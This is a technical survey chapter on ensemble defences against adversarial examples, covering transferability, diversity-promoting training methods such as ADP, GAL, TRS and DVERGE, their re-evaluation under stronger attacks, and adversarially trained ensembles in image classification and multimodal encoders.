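### Why adversarial examples transfer

Separately trained networks often fail on the same altered inputs, as the twelve MNIST networks did in the test described earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that different models tend to make the same mistake. They computed adversarial digits on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

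Their explanation was that models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lowers one model's score for the correct class also lowers another's. Hsu and colleagues make this exact for linear classifiers. Let $\hat w$ be the weights of the attacked model and $w$ those of another, and let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The strongest $L_2$ attack on $\hat w$ with budget $\eta$ changes the other model's margin from $y\,w^\top x$ to

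$$y\,w^\top x - \eta\,\|w\|_2 \cos(w,\hat w).$$

Suppose both models have weights of length 1 and a margin of 0.4, and an attack on one of them has a budget of 0.5. If the weights point the same way, the other model's margin drops to −0.1 and the attack transfers. If the weights are 60 degrees apart, the margin drops only to 0.15, and if they are at a right angle, it stays at 0.4. Shifting the decision boundary without turning it doesn't give this protection, because the angle between the weights stays the same.

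A simpler bound holds for classifiers in general. On a set of attacked inputs, another model's accuracy can exceed the target's by at most the share of those inputs on which the two disagree. If an attack cuts the target's accuracy to 20% and a second model disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked inputs, the second model gets at most 30% right.

Hsu and colleagues tested whether near-optimal decision trees fail on the same inputs, using six datasets with about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees for each. They generated adversarial examples against the best tree and ran the other trees on them. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data were generally more accurate on these examples, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four datasets. The correlation was weaker on the other two, where some trees resisted the attack even though they had matched the best tree on every clean validation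 input. Disagreement on clean data therefore only roughly predicts disagreement under attack.

These results support what Hsu and colleagues call reactive robustness, in which an institution detects an attack on its current model and switches to a different one. Switching requires only one model that withstands the attack and a way to find it, while voting requires most of the models to withstand it. The attack in these tests did not account for the trees held in reserve.

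### Aiming at every member at once

Members can share adversarial examples even when attacks transfer poorly between them. For example, suppose two linear members read the same two input values, member A with weights (1, −0.2) and member B with weights (−0.2, 1). A positive score is correct, both members start at +0.6, and the attacker can change each input value by up to 1.

| Attack | Change to the two values | A's score | B's score |
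|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Aimed at A | −1, +1 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Aimed at B | +1, −1 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Aimed at the average | −1, −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

An attack on either member makes the other more confident in the right answer, so this pair would score very well on a transfer test. But the average of the two has weights (0.4, 0.4), and one step against the sign of those weights makes both members misclassify the input.

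To attack an ensemble of $k$ neural networks with PGD, the attacker repeatedly computes the gradient of the combined output, which sums the contributions of all the members, and moves the image accordingly. Each step takes about $k$ times as much computation as a step against one network. EOT also covers randomised ensembles, because averaging over their random choices means averaging over members. A vote count has no useful gradient, so the attacker uses the margins that determine the votes, as in the median-margin loss of the previous section.

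Diversity increases the perturbation a joint attack needs. For five linear members with equal margins and weights of equal length, an $L_2$ attack on the average needs a perturbation 2.24 times as large as an attack on one member if all the weights are at right angles. If every pair is 60 degrees apart, the factor is only 1.29, and adding more members at that angle never raises it above 1.42. Ordinary training does not push the members' gradients apart, so some defences add a diversity penalty.

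Hsu and colleagues also tried joint attacks on up to ten decision trees, chosen to disagree as much as possible. For each input, they searched all the joint decision regions for a change that fooled every tree already chosen. As they added trees, accuracy under attack rose for the best, average and worst tree, since a change that fools all of them is harder to find. This is some evidence that diversity can help against an attacker who knows all the models. However, beating a vote of ten trees requires fooling only about half of them. The search also takes exponential time, which an attacker can avoid with neural networks because their gradients point towards a joint solution.

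### Weak defences and intrusion detectors

In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues ran an early test of whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They examined three combinations. Two used components meant to complement each other, and the third combined three unrelated detectors of adversarial inputs. An attacker who knew the defence beat all three combinations with small changes to the images.

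*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reviews two studies that reached different conclusions about ensembles in network intrusion detection, where a classifier labels traffic as normal or malicious. Rigaki and Garcia attacked decision trees, support vector machines, random forests and a voting ensemble, and found that the ensembles did not necessarily do better than single models. Debicha and colleagues found an improvement, but they used a different mix of models and replaced one of the two attacks. The outcome depends on which members share weaknesses under a given attack, so neither result can be generalized to all ensembles.

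Alatawi's own experiments cover eight attacks and fifteen detectors on a dataset that merges several collections of network traffic. An adversarially trained ensemble cut the average attack success rate, the share of altered malicious samples that pass as normal, from 0.41 to 0.03. But the adversarial samples came from a separate neural network and were then tested on the detectors, so the experiment measures resistance to transfer. The two-member example shows that an ensemble can resist transfer completely and still be fooled by an attack on its combined output. The study also combines adversarial training with ensembling, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from having several members.

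### Two vision encoders in one system

A multimodal language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features, which are passed to a language model. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built such systems with one or two encoders and attacked them with the adaptive-step PGD used in AutoAttack.

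Their encoders differ greatly in robustness. CLIP, a standard encoder trained on pairs of images and captions, has no defence. FARE is a version of CLIP with some adversarial training, kept close enough to the original to replace it in existing systems. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H are large encoders with much more adversarial training. The table gives results on clean images and under an $L_\infty$ attack at 4/255. For COCO, CIDEr measures how well the captions agree with ones written by people, and it can exceed 100. VQAv2 answers are scored by accuracy.

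| Encoders | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 75.7% | 34.8% |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 | 66.7% | 42.5% |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 93.8 | 66.4% | 51.0% |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 68.0% | 52.1% |
| AdvXL-G + CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 76.3% | 32.6% |
| AdvXL-G + FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 | 67.9% | 42.8% |
| AdvXL-G + AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 68.6% | 52.1% |

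Malik and colleagues conclude that the least robust encoder limits the robustness of the whole system. The figures fit this closely, though pairs sometimes score a few points above their weaker encoder. Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G removed most of AdvXL-G's robustness. Pairing the two strongest encoders did no harm but gained almost nothing over using one of them.

All the scores under attack are upper bounds, and some are loose. In a similar set of systems, the ordinary attack at 8/255 left CLIP with 26% accuracy on VQAv2, and a stronger version cut that to zero.

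The AdvXL-G and CLIP encoders come close to failing on different inputs, as the argument for ensembles requires, but the pair was still almost as fragile as CLIP alone. COCO images attacked at 8/255 to fool the CLIP system reduced its score to 2.0, while the AdvXL-G system scored 109.8 on them, almost the same as on clean images. Images attacked to fool the AdvXL-G system cut its score to 46.6 but left the CLIP system at 113.8. Transfer between the encoders therefore cannot explain the pair's collapse.

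Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Attacks on CLIP barely affected FARE, which scored 114.1, while attacks on FARE reduced CLIP's score to 44.9. Testing only one direction would have given the wrong impression of how much these two related encoders share.

### Merging features and counting votes

The pair failed because the language model combined both encoders' features into one answer. Suppose the next layer adds two numbers, +3 from a robust encoder and +3 from a fragile one, and a positive total means "cat". Within the budget, the attacker can move the robust encoder's number by 1 and the fragile encoder's by 10. Because adding the numbers doesn't limit how far one encoder can shift the total, it falls from +6 to −5, although the robust encoder's number alone would still be positive, at +2.

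Training on clean images probably made this worse. The pair's clean scores almost match CLIP's and are well above AdvXL-G's on COCO, which suggests that the language model learned to rely mainly on CLIP's features. Those features work better on clean images, and ordinary training does not penalize the model for relying on them.

Let $r_i$ be the size of the smallest change to a given image that fools member $i$. If an odd number of members decide by majority vote, an attacker must fool more than half of them with the same change, so that change must be at least as large as the median of the $r_i$. For example, if three members have $r_i$ of 0.5/255, 6/255 and 9/255, no change smaller than 6/255 can fool the ensemble, even though 0.5/255 is enough to fool one member. The attacker may need a change larger than 6/255, because a change that fools one member may not fool another.

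Averaging probabilities falls between the two. In an ensemble of three, one member can shift the mean by at most one third. If an attack pushes one member's probability for the correct class to zero, the other two outweigh it if they stay at 0.9, which gives a mean of 0.6, but not if they are at 0.6, which gives a mean of 0.4.

Voting has drawbacks in a multimodal system. Each member has to produce a complete answer, and an ensemble of two has no majority when its members disagree. Captions rarely match word for word, so counting votes requires some way to decide which captions agree. The median rule is also only as useful as the median member, which is easy to fool if the networks are undefended.

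## Training the members to differ

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to fail on the same altered images. Several defences try to prevent this during training, usually by training all $K$ members together on a loss of the form

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(x,y) + \lambda\,R(x,y),$$

where $L_k$ is member $k$'s ordinary classification loss, $R$ is a penalty that grows as the members become more alike, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers have disagreed about what should differ. Candidates include the members' wrong answers, their gradients, the features they rely on, the precision of their arithmetic and the question each one answers. None of these defences requires adversarial training, and their designers hoped to lose less clean accuracy by doing without it.

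### Different wrong answers

All the members should agree on the correct class, so Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, measure diversity only among the wrong ones. Their defence, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each member's class probabilities for an image, deletes the entry for the correct class and rescales the rest to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$, the diversity of the ensemble is

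$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(\tilde M^\top \tilde M).$$

The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if any two coincide. Suppose two members each give "cat" a probability of 0.7 and split the remaining 0.3 between "dog" and "ship". If both give "dog" 0.2 and "ship" 0.1, the determinant is 0. If one of them swaps those two values, the cosine of the angle between the vectors is 0.8, and the determinant is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. If one puts all 0.3 on "dog" and the other puts it all on "ship", the determinant is 1.

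ADP combines this measure with an entropy term:

$$\mathrm{ADP} = \alpha\,\mathcal H(\bar F) + \beta \log(\mathrm{ED}), \qquad \mathcal H(\bar F) = -\sum_j \bar F_j \log \bar F_j,$$

where $\bar F$ is the mean of the members' predictions. Training minimises the members' summed cross-entropy minus ADP. The entropy is high when the mean prediction is spread over many classes, and Pang and colleagues prove that the determinant has no effect on the ideal solution without it. Rescaling to length 1 hides how much probability the wrong classes hold, so the ideal members would still put everything on the correct class. With both terms, three ideal members on a ten-class task share out the nine wrong classes, three each, and the division can change from image to image.

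ADP is meant to make an attack that pushes one member towards "dog" fail on members that give "dog" no probability. But it only measures predictions on unaltered training images. Two members can rank the wrong classes differently for an image and still both switch to "dog" under the same small change.

On CIFAR-10, ADP raised the error of each of three small networks by about one point but slightly lowered the ensemble's error, from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. The entropy term alone raised it to 43.2%, so about four-fifths of the gain came without any explicit reward for diversity. Pang and colleagues note that the members were also much more diverse than normal with the entropy term alone, which may have helped. Flatter predictions may also have made a short attack less effective. With the weights they used,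 their formula gives the ideal members only about 59% confidence in the correct class.

### Different gradients

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a more direct approach is to make the members' gradients point in different directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, do this with a penalty called the gradient alignment loss (GAL). If $g_a$ is the gradient of member $a$'s loss with respect to the image, then

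$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a,g_b)\big), \qquad \cos(g_a,g_b) = \frac{g_a^\top g_b}{\|g_a\|_2\,\|g_b\|_2}.$$

This is a smooth substitute for the largest cosine between any two members. For three members with gradients at right angles, GAL is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. If one pair instead has a cosine of 0.9, GAL rises to about 1.50. The usual ReLU activation produces many zeros in the gradients, which blocks training through the penalty, so Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced it with a "leaky" version that has a nonzero slope everywhere.

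A cosine of −1 between gradients has been described as ideal for two members, but two accurate members cannot have opposite gradients everywhere, because both members' losses for "cat" must eventually rise on any path from a picture of a cat to a picture of a dog. Larger ensembles have a stricter limit, because the largest pairwise cosine among $N$ gradients cannot be below $-1/(N-1)$, or −0.5 for three members. If three gradients of equal length reach that limit, they sum to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient of the summed loss has no direction to follow at that image. This could be gradient masking, since the gradients may line up again a short distance away.

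Kariyappa and Qureshi claimed only that their gradient alignment loss (GAL) helps resist transfer attacks. Their attacker knew the architecture and training data and computed adversarial examples on a separately trained ensemble. For five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, GAL raised accuracy under the strongest of five such attacks from 8.6% to 50.0% at a perturbation budget of 0.03, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. At three times that budget, accuracy under attack was only 11.7% with GAL. With a smaller network and a budget of 0.03, GAL reached 35.0%, training on adversarial examples computed against other, fixed models reached 59.9%, and combining the two methods reached 66.9%.

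*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a similar measure, the gradient diversity rating, and reports that it correlates with ensemble robustness. How informative this correlation is depends on the attacks used to measure robustness.

### Two members at right angles

A two-member example shows how little gradients at right angles can guarantee. The inputs are points $(x_1,x_2)$. One member's score is $x_1$, the other's is $x_2$, and a positive score is correct. At $(1,1)$ both members are right, and their gradients are at right angles. An FGSM attack on either member changes only that member's coordinate, so it never transfers to the other.

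The average of the two scores, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, is zero on the line $x_1+x_2=0$. The table gives the distance from $(1,1)$ to the decision boundary.

| Classifier | $L_2$ distance | $L_\infty$ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Either member alone | 1 | 1 |
| Average of both | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ | 1 |

Averaging makes the ensemble harder to fool under an $L_2$ budget but not under an $L_\infty$ budget. With a budget of 1.01 per coordinate, the attacker can move to $(-0.01,-0.01)$, where both members are wrong. An $L_\infty$ budget limits each coordinate separately, so changing one coordinate to fool one member doesn't reduce how far the attacker can change the other coordinate to fool the second.

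The result changes if the members use the same coordinates. With scores of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ at the point $(1,0)$, the gradients are also at right angles, but averaging doubles the $L_\infty$ distance from 0.5 to 1. The cosine in GAL alone therefore doesn't determine how much an ensemble gains under the $L_\infty$ budgets that most image experiments use. The gain also depends on whether the gradients cancel on the same pixels.

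### Smoothness as well as right angles

The gradients of real networks change from point to point. *TRS* (2021) shows that two models' decision boundaries can therefore lie arbitrarily close together even when their gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. For example, the boundaries could be two staircases that climb along the same diagonal, with one running across wherever the other runs up. An attacker who moves an input across the diagonal fools both models.

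TRS, short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, therefore controls smoothness as well. A model is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $L_2$ distance, so a linear loss has $\beta=0$. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two members have loss gradients of length $g$ with cosine $s$, and each fails only after its loss has risen by $m$. A change of $L_2$ length $\epsilon$ can fool both only if

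$$2m \le \epsilon g\sqrt{2+2s} + \beta\epsilon^2.$$

With $g=m=1$ and $s=0$, fooling a linear pair takes a change of at least 1.41, as in the two-member example. The guaranteed minimum falls to 0.87 for $\beta=1$ and to 0.51 for $\beta=5$. Gradients at right angles at the starting image therefore provide less protection as the loss surface becomes rougher.

*TRS* proves both upper and lower bounds on transfer. The lower bound for a targeted attack, which aims at a particular wrong class, is

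$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\epsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline S}.$$

The attacker computes adversarial examples on model $F$, where they fail with probability at most $\alpha$, and uses them against model $G$. The models' clean error rates are $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$, and $\underline S$ is the lowest cosine between their gradients at any input. The constants $c_F$ and $c_G$ depend on each model's losses, gradient lengths and smoothness. As the gradients become more alike, the last term shrinks and the guaranteed rate of transfer rises.

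The lower bound is more useful as a qualitative guide than for numerical estimates. If $F$ and $G$ are the same model, every successful attack transfers. But $c_F$ is a maximum over inputs and $c_G$ is a minimum of a slightly smaller quantity, so $c_F$ is at least as large as $c_G$. With a perfect attack, no clean errors and a positive denominator, this makes the bound zero or negative, so it doesn't guarantee that any attack transfers.

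The upper bound is more useful to a defender because it implies that attacks transfer poorly between smooth models whose gradients are at right angles. TRS training therefore penalises both gradient similarity and lack of smoothness. However, the theorems use the extreme values of the cosine between gradients over all possible inputs, but training can only influence the cosine at the points it visits. *LOTOS* (2024) describes TRS training as a heuristic that outperformed earlier ones. *TRS* reports better results than six other ensemble methods under eight white-box attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

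### Different non-robust features

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a theory about why networks share weaknesses. Image datasets contain "non-robust" features, patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to people and are sensitive to tiny changes. Networks learn these features because they improve clean accuracy, and networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar ones.

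DVERGE makes these features visible by transferring them to another image. Take a picture $x$ of a cat and an unrelated picture $x_s$ of a ship. For member $j$, the method uses PGD to find

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \|f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $f_j^{\,l}$ is the output of the member's inner layer $l$. The result still looks like a ship, but layer $l$ responds to it much as it would to the cat, so member $j$ tends to answer "cat". Each other member $i$ then learns to answer "ship", the label $y_s$ of the original picture:

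$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb E\sum_{j\ne i} L_{f_i}(x'_j, y_s).$$

A member that relied on the same non-robust features as member $j$ would predict "cat" and incur a large loss. Yang and colleagues first considered subtracting a diversity score from the classification loss, but the score has no upper limit, so training could diverge. They dropped the loss on clean images because the altered ships remain close to real ones.

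After normal training, DVERGE repeats the following steps for each batch:

1. Draw target images and unrelated source images.
2. Compute one set of altered source images for each member.
3. Update every member once, using the images computed for the others.

This takes about as much compute as adversarial training, but a member never trains on attacks against itself, so it can satisfy the objective by relying on other non-robust features.

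DVERGE greatly reduced transfer between members. For three ResNet-20s at a budget of 0.03, only 3–6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another. In the same test, 60–70% transferred between members trained with ADP. With GAL, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members, so its penalty on gradient angles did not stop members from failing on the same examples.

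DVERGE ensembles were more accurate under white-box attack than those trained with ADP or GAL, but Yang and colleagues call their accuracy "still quite low". They expected this, since DVERGE makes the members' vulnerabilities differ but does not remove them. As in the two-member example, a joint attack can succeed even when attacks on single members do not transfer.

Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave five-member ensembles higher clean accuracy and better resistance to transfer attacks than adversarial training alone, but less robustness to white-box attacks with larger budgets. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker white-box results to limited capacity, because a network that uses more of its capacity for diverse non-robust features has less left for robust ones.

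### Different codes and different precision

Error-correcting output codes give each member a different task. In Verma and Swami's version, as described by Tramèr and colleagues, every class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member learns to output one digit of it. The ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the members' combined output. With six members, the codewords could be as follows.

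| Class | Codeword |
|---|---|
| Cat | 000000 |
| Dog | 111100 |
| Ship | 001111 |

Any two codewords differ in four places, so the ensemble still gives the right answer if one member is completely wrong. Some members in this small example have the same task, but there are 511 ways to divide ten classes into two groups. The hope is that members with different tasks will have different weaknesses. But the code does not help if the attacker can change several digits at once, and all the members still learn from the same images.

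EMPIR, by Sen and colleagues, varies the precision of the members' arithmetic and takes a majority vote. Its CIFAR-10 version has one full-precision network and two low-precision ones. Both low-precision networks store activations in 2 bits, which allows only four values. One stores its weights in 4 bits and the other in 2. A perturbation tuned to the full-precision network might not have the same effect on networks that round so heavily, but rounding can also mask gradients.

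### Stronger attacks on the same defences

Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated ADP, error-correcting codes and EMPIR on CIFAR-10. All budgets in the table are $L_\infty$, and 0.031 is the usual 8/255.

| Defence | First reported accuracy | Problem with the first attack | Changed attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 48.4% at 0.01 | Ten short steps, too few to converge | Longer steps, more of them, repeated starts and a different kind of attack | 0% at 0.01 |
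| Error-correcting codes | 57% at 0.031 | Numerically unstable gradients | Unstable operations removed, hinge loss, all nine wrong classes targeted | Under 5% at 0.031 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 40 steps of standard PGD | 100 steps on the mean of the members' probabilities | 1.5% at 0.031 |

The ADP evaluation used many attacks, but several were nearly identical. Oddly, PGD did less damage than BIM, which differs only in starting at the original image instead of at a random point. The step size may explain this. Each attack took ten steps of one-tenth of the budget, so a pixel could move by at most the full budget. A pixel starting at its original value could just reach the limit, but one starting on the opposite side of that value from the limit could not.

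Tramèr and colleagues also found it suspicious that ADP appeared to beat adversarial training at a budget of 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. However, the first figure comes from the PGD attack and the second from BIM. ADP was ahead under BIM, by 31.0% to 27.8%, but behind under PGD, by 30.4% to 32.8%.

They were still right to suspect the attack. At a budget of 0.01, tripling the step size reduced ADP's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. For the images still classified correctly, they switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%.

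These results remove the evidence that ADP provides white-box robustness. Its accuracy was zero at about a third of the usual perturbation budget. It might still help slightly at smaller budgets, but that would be a much weaker result than the one first reported.

The original results for error-correcting codes showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, a clear sign that the attack had failed. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A fixed classifier gives identical images one label, so it can be right on at most 10% of a test set with ten equally common classes. The attack failed because a chain of functions and logarithms between the members' outputs and the loss made the gradients unreliable. Removing the chain and changing the loss cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from 57% to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class separately, with five random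 starts, brought it below 5%.

EMPIR's two figures are for different budgets, but every adversarial example within 0.031 is also within 0.1, so the accuracy at 0.1 can be no higher than 1.5% on the same images. The successful attack averaged the members' probabilities instead of using a loss that matched the majority vote, although Tramèr and colleagues expected that a more careful loss might be necessary.

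Their study predates DVERGE and TRS, so it does not refute either, but it is a reason to treat the white-box results for TRS as upper bounds on its robustness that a better attack could lower.

### Attackers who cannot see the members

A defence that fails against white-box attackers might still stop attackers who have to work through a substitute model. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested this for nine defences in *Beware the Black-Box*. Their stronger attacker has some or all of the training images, labels them by querying the defended model, trains a substitute on the labelled images, and uses the substitute for a transfer attack.

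ADP and error-correcting codes gave little or no protection even in the easier setting. Under these attacks, ADP was slightly less accurate than an undefended network on CIFAR-10, which Mahmood and colleagues could not explain. It was about equal to one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Error-correcting codes did worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 except when the attacker had only 1% of the training data, but they improved accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by an average of 6.8 percentage points.

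A third ensemble, BUZz, did much better. Each network receives a differently transformed copy of the image, and the system rejects the input unless all the networks agree. Under one of the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, the version with eight networks handled 66.7 percentage points more of the attacked images correctly than an undefended network, but it lost about 17 points of clean accuracy. Much of the benefit may come from rejection, since an attacker must push all eight networks to the same wrong label. Rejections also deprive the attacker of labels for training the substitute. However, the transformations are secret, so this result doesn't show how BUZz would perform against an attacker who knew them.

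In *Resilience from Diversity*, Jasser and Garibay (2021) tried to make the members' weights differ. Whenever the first layers of two members became too similar, they added small amounts to selected weights in that layer. They then picked one of ten members at random to answer each query. They report that this raised robustness on CIFAR-10 by at least 15%. In their attack scenario, the attacker computes each adversarial image on one random member and another member usually classifies it, so the experiment largely measures how well attacks transfer between members. Different weights also do not guarantee different behaviour, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's answers.

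### Diversity and transfer in later work

DVERGE's 3–6% is good evidence that training can reduce transfer, at least between members with the same architecture and at the budget tested, even though ADP, error-correcting codes and EMPIR failed under better attacks. GAL also helped against substitutes in its designers' tests, but many attacks still transferred between its members when Yang and colleagues tested it. None of these results establishes robustness to an attacker who computes one change against all the members.

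Later work without adversarial training has had mixed results. Hsu and colleagues' joint attacks on decision trees provide some evidence that diversity helps, but *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which relied on differences between a network's layers, lost most of its claimed robustness when it was re-evaluated.

Ensemble methods increasingly combine diversity with adversarial training. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) briefly reviews these methods, though it is mainly about removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. Some methods train against adversarial examples from various publicly available models. Others save time by generating training examples with faster but weaker attacks, and encourage diversity in the members' internal representations. A weak training attack can leave such a combination less robust than adversarial training alone, as with several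 of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

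## Adversarially trained members, averaged or picked at random

Most of the diversity methods failed because each member was still easy to fool, and one change to the input could fool several at once. Adversarial training makes each member harder to fool. But a single adversarially trained network is already fairly robust, so an ensemble of them has to be enough of an improvement to warrant using several networks.

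### Two meanings of "ensemble adversarial training"

The term "ensemble adversarial training" can refer to two different procedures. In the version that Tramèr and others introduced in 2018, the ensemble exists only during training. One new network is trained on adversarial examples computed in turn on several fixed, pretrained networks and on the new network itself, usually with a single-step attack. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) explain in *Strength in Numbers* that the examples from the fixed networks do not depend on the new network, so it cannot simply learn to defeat the procedure that generates them. The trained network resists transfer attacks well, and did better than GAL in Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests. There is less reason to expect it to resist white-box attacks, because many of the training examples target other networks and a single-step attack is weak.

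The rest of this section covers the other procedure, which trains an ensemble adversarially and then uses all of its members to classify.

### Averaging robust networks

Grefenstette and colleagues treated the ensemble as one large network. For each batch of CIFAR-10 images, they ran seven attack steps against the members' average prediction, then updated all the members to reduce the loss of that average on both the clean and attacked images. The members differed only in their random starting parameters.

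They compared this ensemble with one adversarially trained network, a wider network with about as many parameters as two members, and two networks that they adversarially trained separately and then averaged. The table gives accuracy after 500 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Two undefended networks, averaged | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarially trained | 47% |
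| Two networks, trained separately and averaged | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 52% |

Averaging separately trained members gained three points over a single network, no more than widening that network did, while joint training gained eight. The loss may explain the difference. Suppose two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on an attacked image. If the weaker member is trained alone, its loss is $-\log p_2$, whose slope at 0.1 has size 10, so the image strongly affects its parameter updates. If the two are trained jointly, their loss is $-\log\frac{p_1+p_2}{2}$, whose slope in $p_2$ has size only $1/(p_1+p_2)=1$. The image then affects the weaker member's updates much less, so more of that member's capacity can go to fitting other images.

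The members of a four-network ensemble seem to have each learned part of the task. Individually, their accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 79.1% on clean inputs and from 23.7% to 43.9% under the strongest attack tried. Together they reached 87.6% and 49.7%, respectively. Such an ensemble is closer to a single network with four branches than to four robust classifiers that can substitute for each other, and removing a member could reduce its accuracy considerably.

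Grefenstette and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking the members' scores before they were converted to probabilities, and by doubling the number of steps until accuracy stopped falling. They found no large drop, but they could not rule out a stronger attack, and their study predates AutoAttack. Going from two members to four raised clean accuracy slightly but left accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 52%.

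### Boosting the worst-case margin

Joint training has to hold every member in memory at once. Boosting avoids this by building an ensemble one member at a time, with each new member concentrating on the cases that the existing ones handle badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, adapted it to adversarial examples. (This is not the team that re-evaluated *Ensemble everything everywhere*.) Their method, MRBoost, looks for member weights $Q$ that solve

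$$\max_Q\; \min_{(x,y),\;\delta,\;y'\neq y}\; \Big([h_Q(x+\delta)]_y-[h_Q(x+\delta)]_{y'}\Big),$$

where $[h_Q(x)]_j$ is the weighted share of members that choose class $j$. The inner minimum runs over all training images, all permitted changes $\delta$ and all wrong classes $y'$. If the result is positive, the weighted vote is right on every training image whatever the attacker does.

Members can achieve this without being robust themselves. Suppose an attacker can change a picture of a cat in three ways, and each makes a different member classify it as a dog.

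| | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | dog | cat | cat |
| Member B | cat | dog | cat |
| Member C | cat | cat | dog |
| Vote | cat | cat | cat |

Every member has a robust accuracy of zero on this picture, but the vote is still right by two to one under every change, so the worst-case margin is $\frac23-\frac13=\frac13$.

Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when their framework reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training set. The condition is that, for any way of spreading weight over images, changes and wrong classes, some available classifier chooses the right class more often than the specified wrong one by at least a fixed amount $\tau$. The example meets this condition with $\tau=\frac13$. However the attacker spreads weight over the three changes, at least one gets no more than a third, and the member fooled by that change is right on the rest. An earlier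 boosting method by Abernethy and colleagues needs each member to be right under every permitted change, so it could not use A, B and C. Zhang and colleagues also show that no boosting framework can give the same guarantee under a weaker condition.

The theorems apply to training images and assume an exact solution to the optimisation problem. With neural networks, nobody can search all the permitted changes or find the best possible new member, and good margins on training images may not carry over to test images. Researchers therefore have to measure MRBoost's robustness by attacking it, as they do for any other defence without a certificate.

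### Pairs of similar images

Theories of ensembles often compare the ensemble's error with the average error of its members. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, wanted a comparison with a single network trained on its own. Their argument starts from a side effect of adversarial training, which flattens the loss around each image and so makes it harder to separate two images of different classes that lie close together. They call such images an ambiguous pair if

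$$\|x_i-x_j\|_2 \le \frac{1}{J B\sqrt{C(\tilde\lambda^2-\xi)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\tilde\lambda$ bounds the curvature of the loss, $B$ bounds a quantity computed from the network's weights and slopes, $\xi$ is another constant of the network, and $J>2$ is adjustable.

Suppose two networks classify a picture of a cat and a very similar picture of a dog. Network A predicts "cat" for both, with probability 0.70 on the cat picture and 0.55 on the dog picture. Network B predicts "dog" for both, with probability 0.55 on the cat picture and 0.70 on the dog picture. Each network gets one picture right. Their average gives the correct class a probability of $(0.70+0.45)/2=0.575$ on both pictures, so the ensemble gets both right. If both networks had predicted "cat" for both pictures, the ensemble would have too, and it would still get the dog wrong. If each network is equally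 likely to predict "cat" for both pictures or "dog" for both, independently of the other, averaging halves the expected error on such pairs from 50% to 25%.

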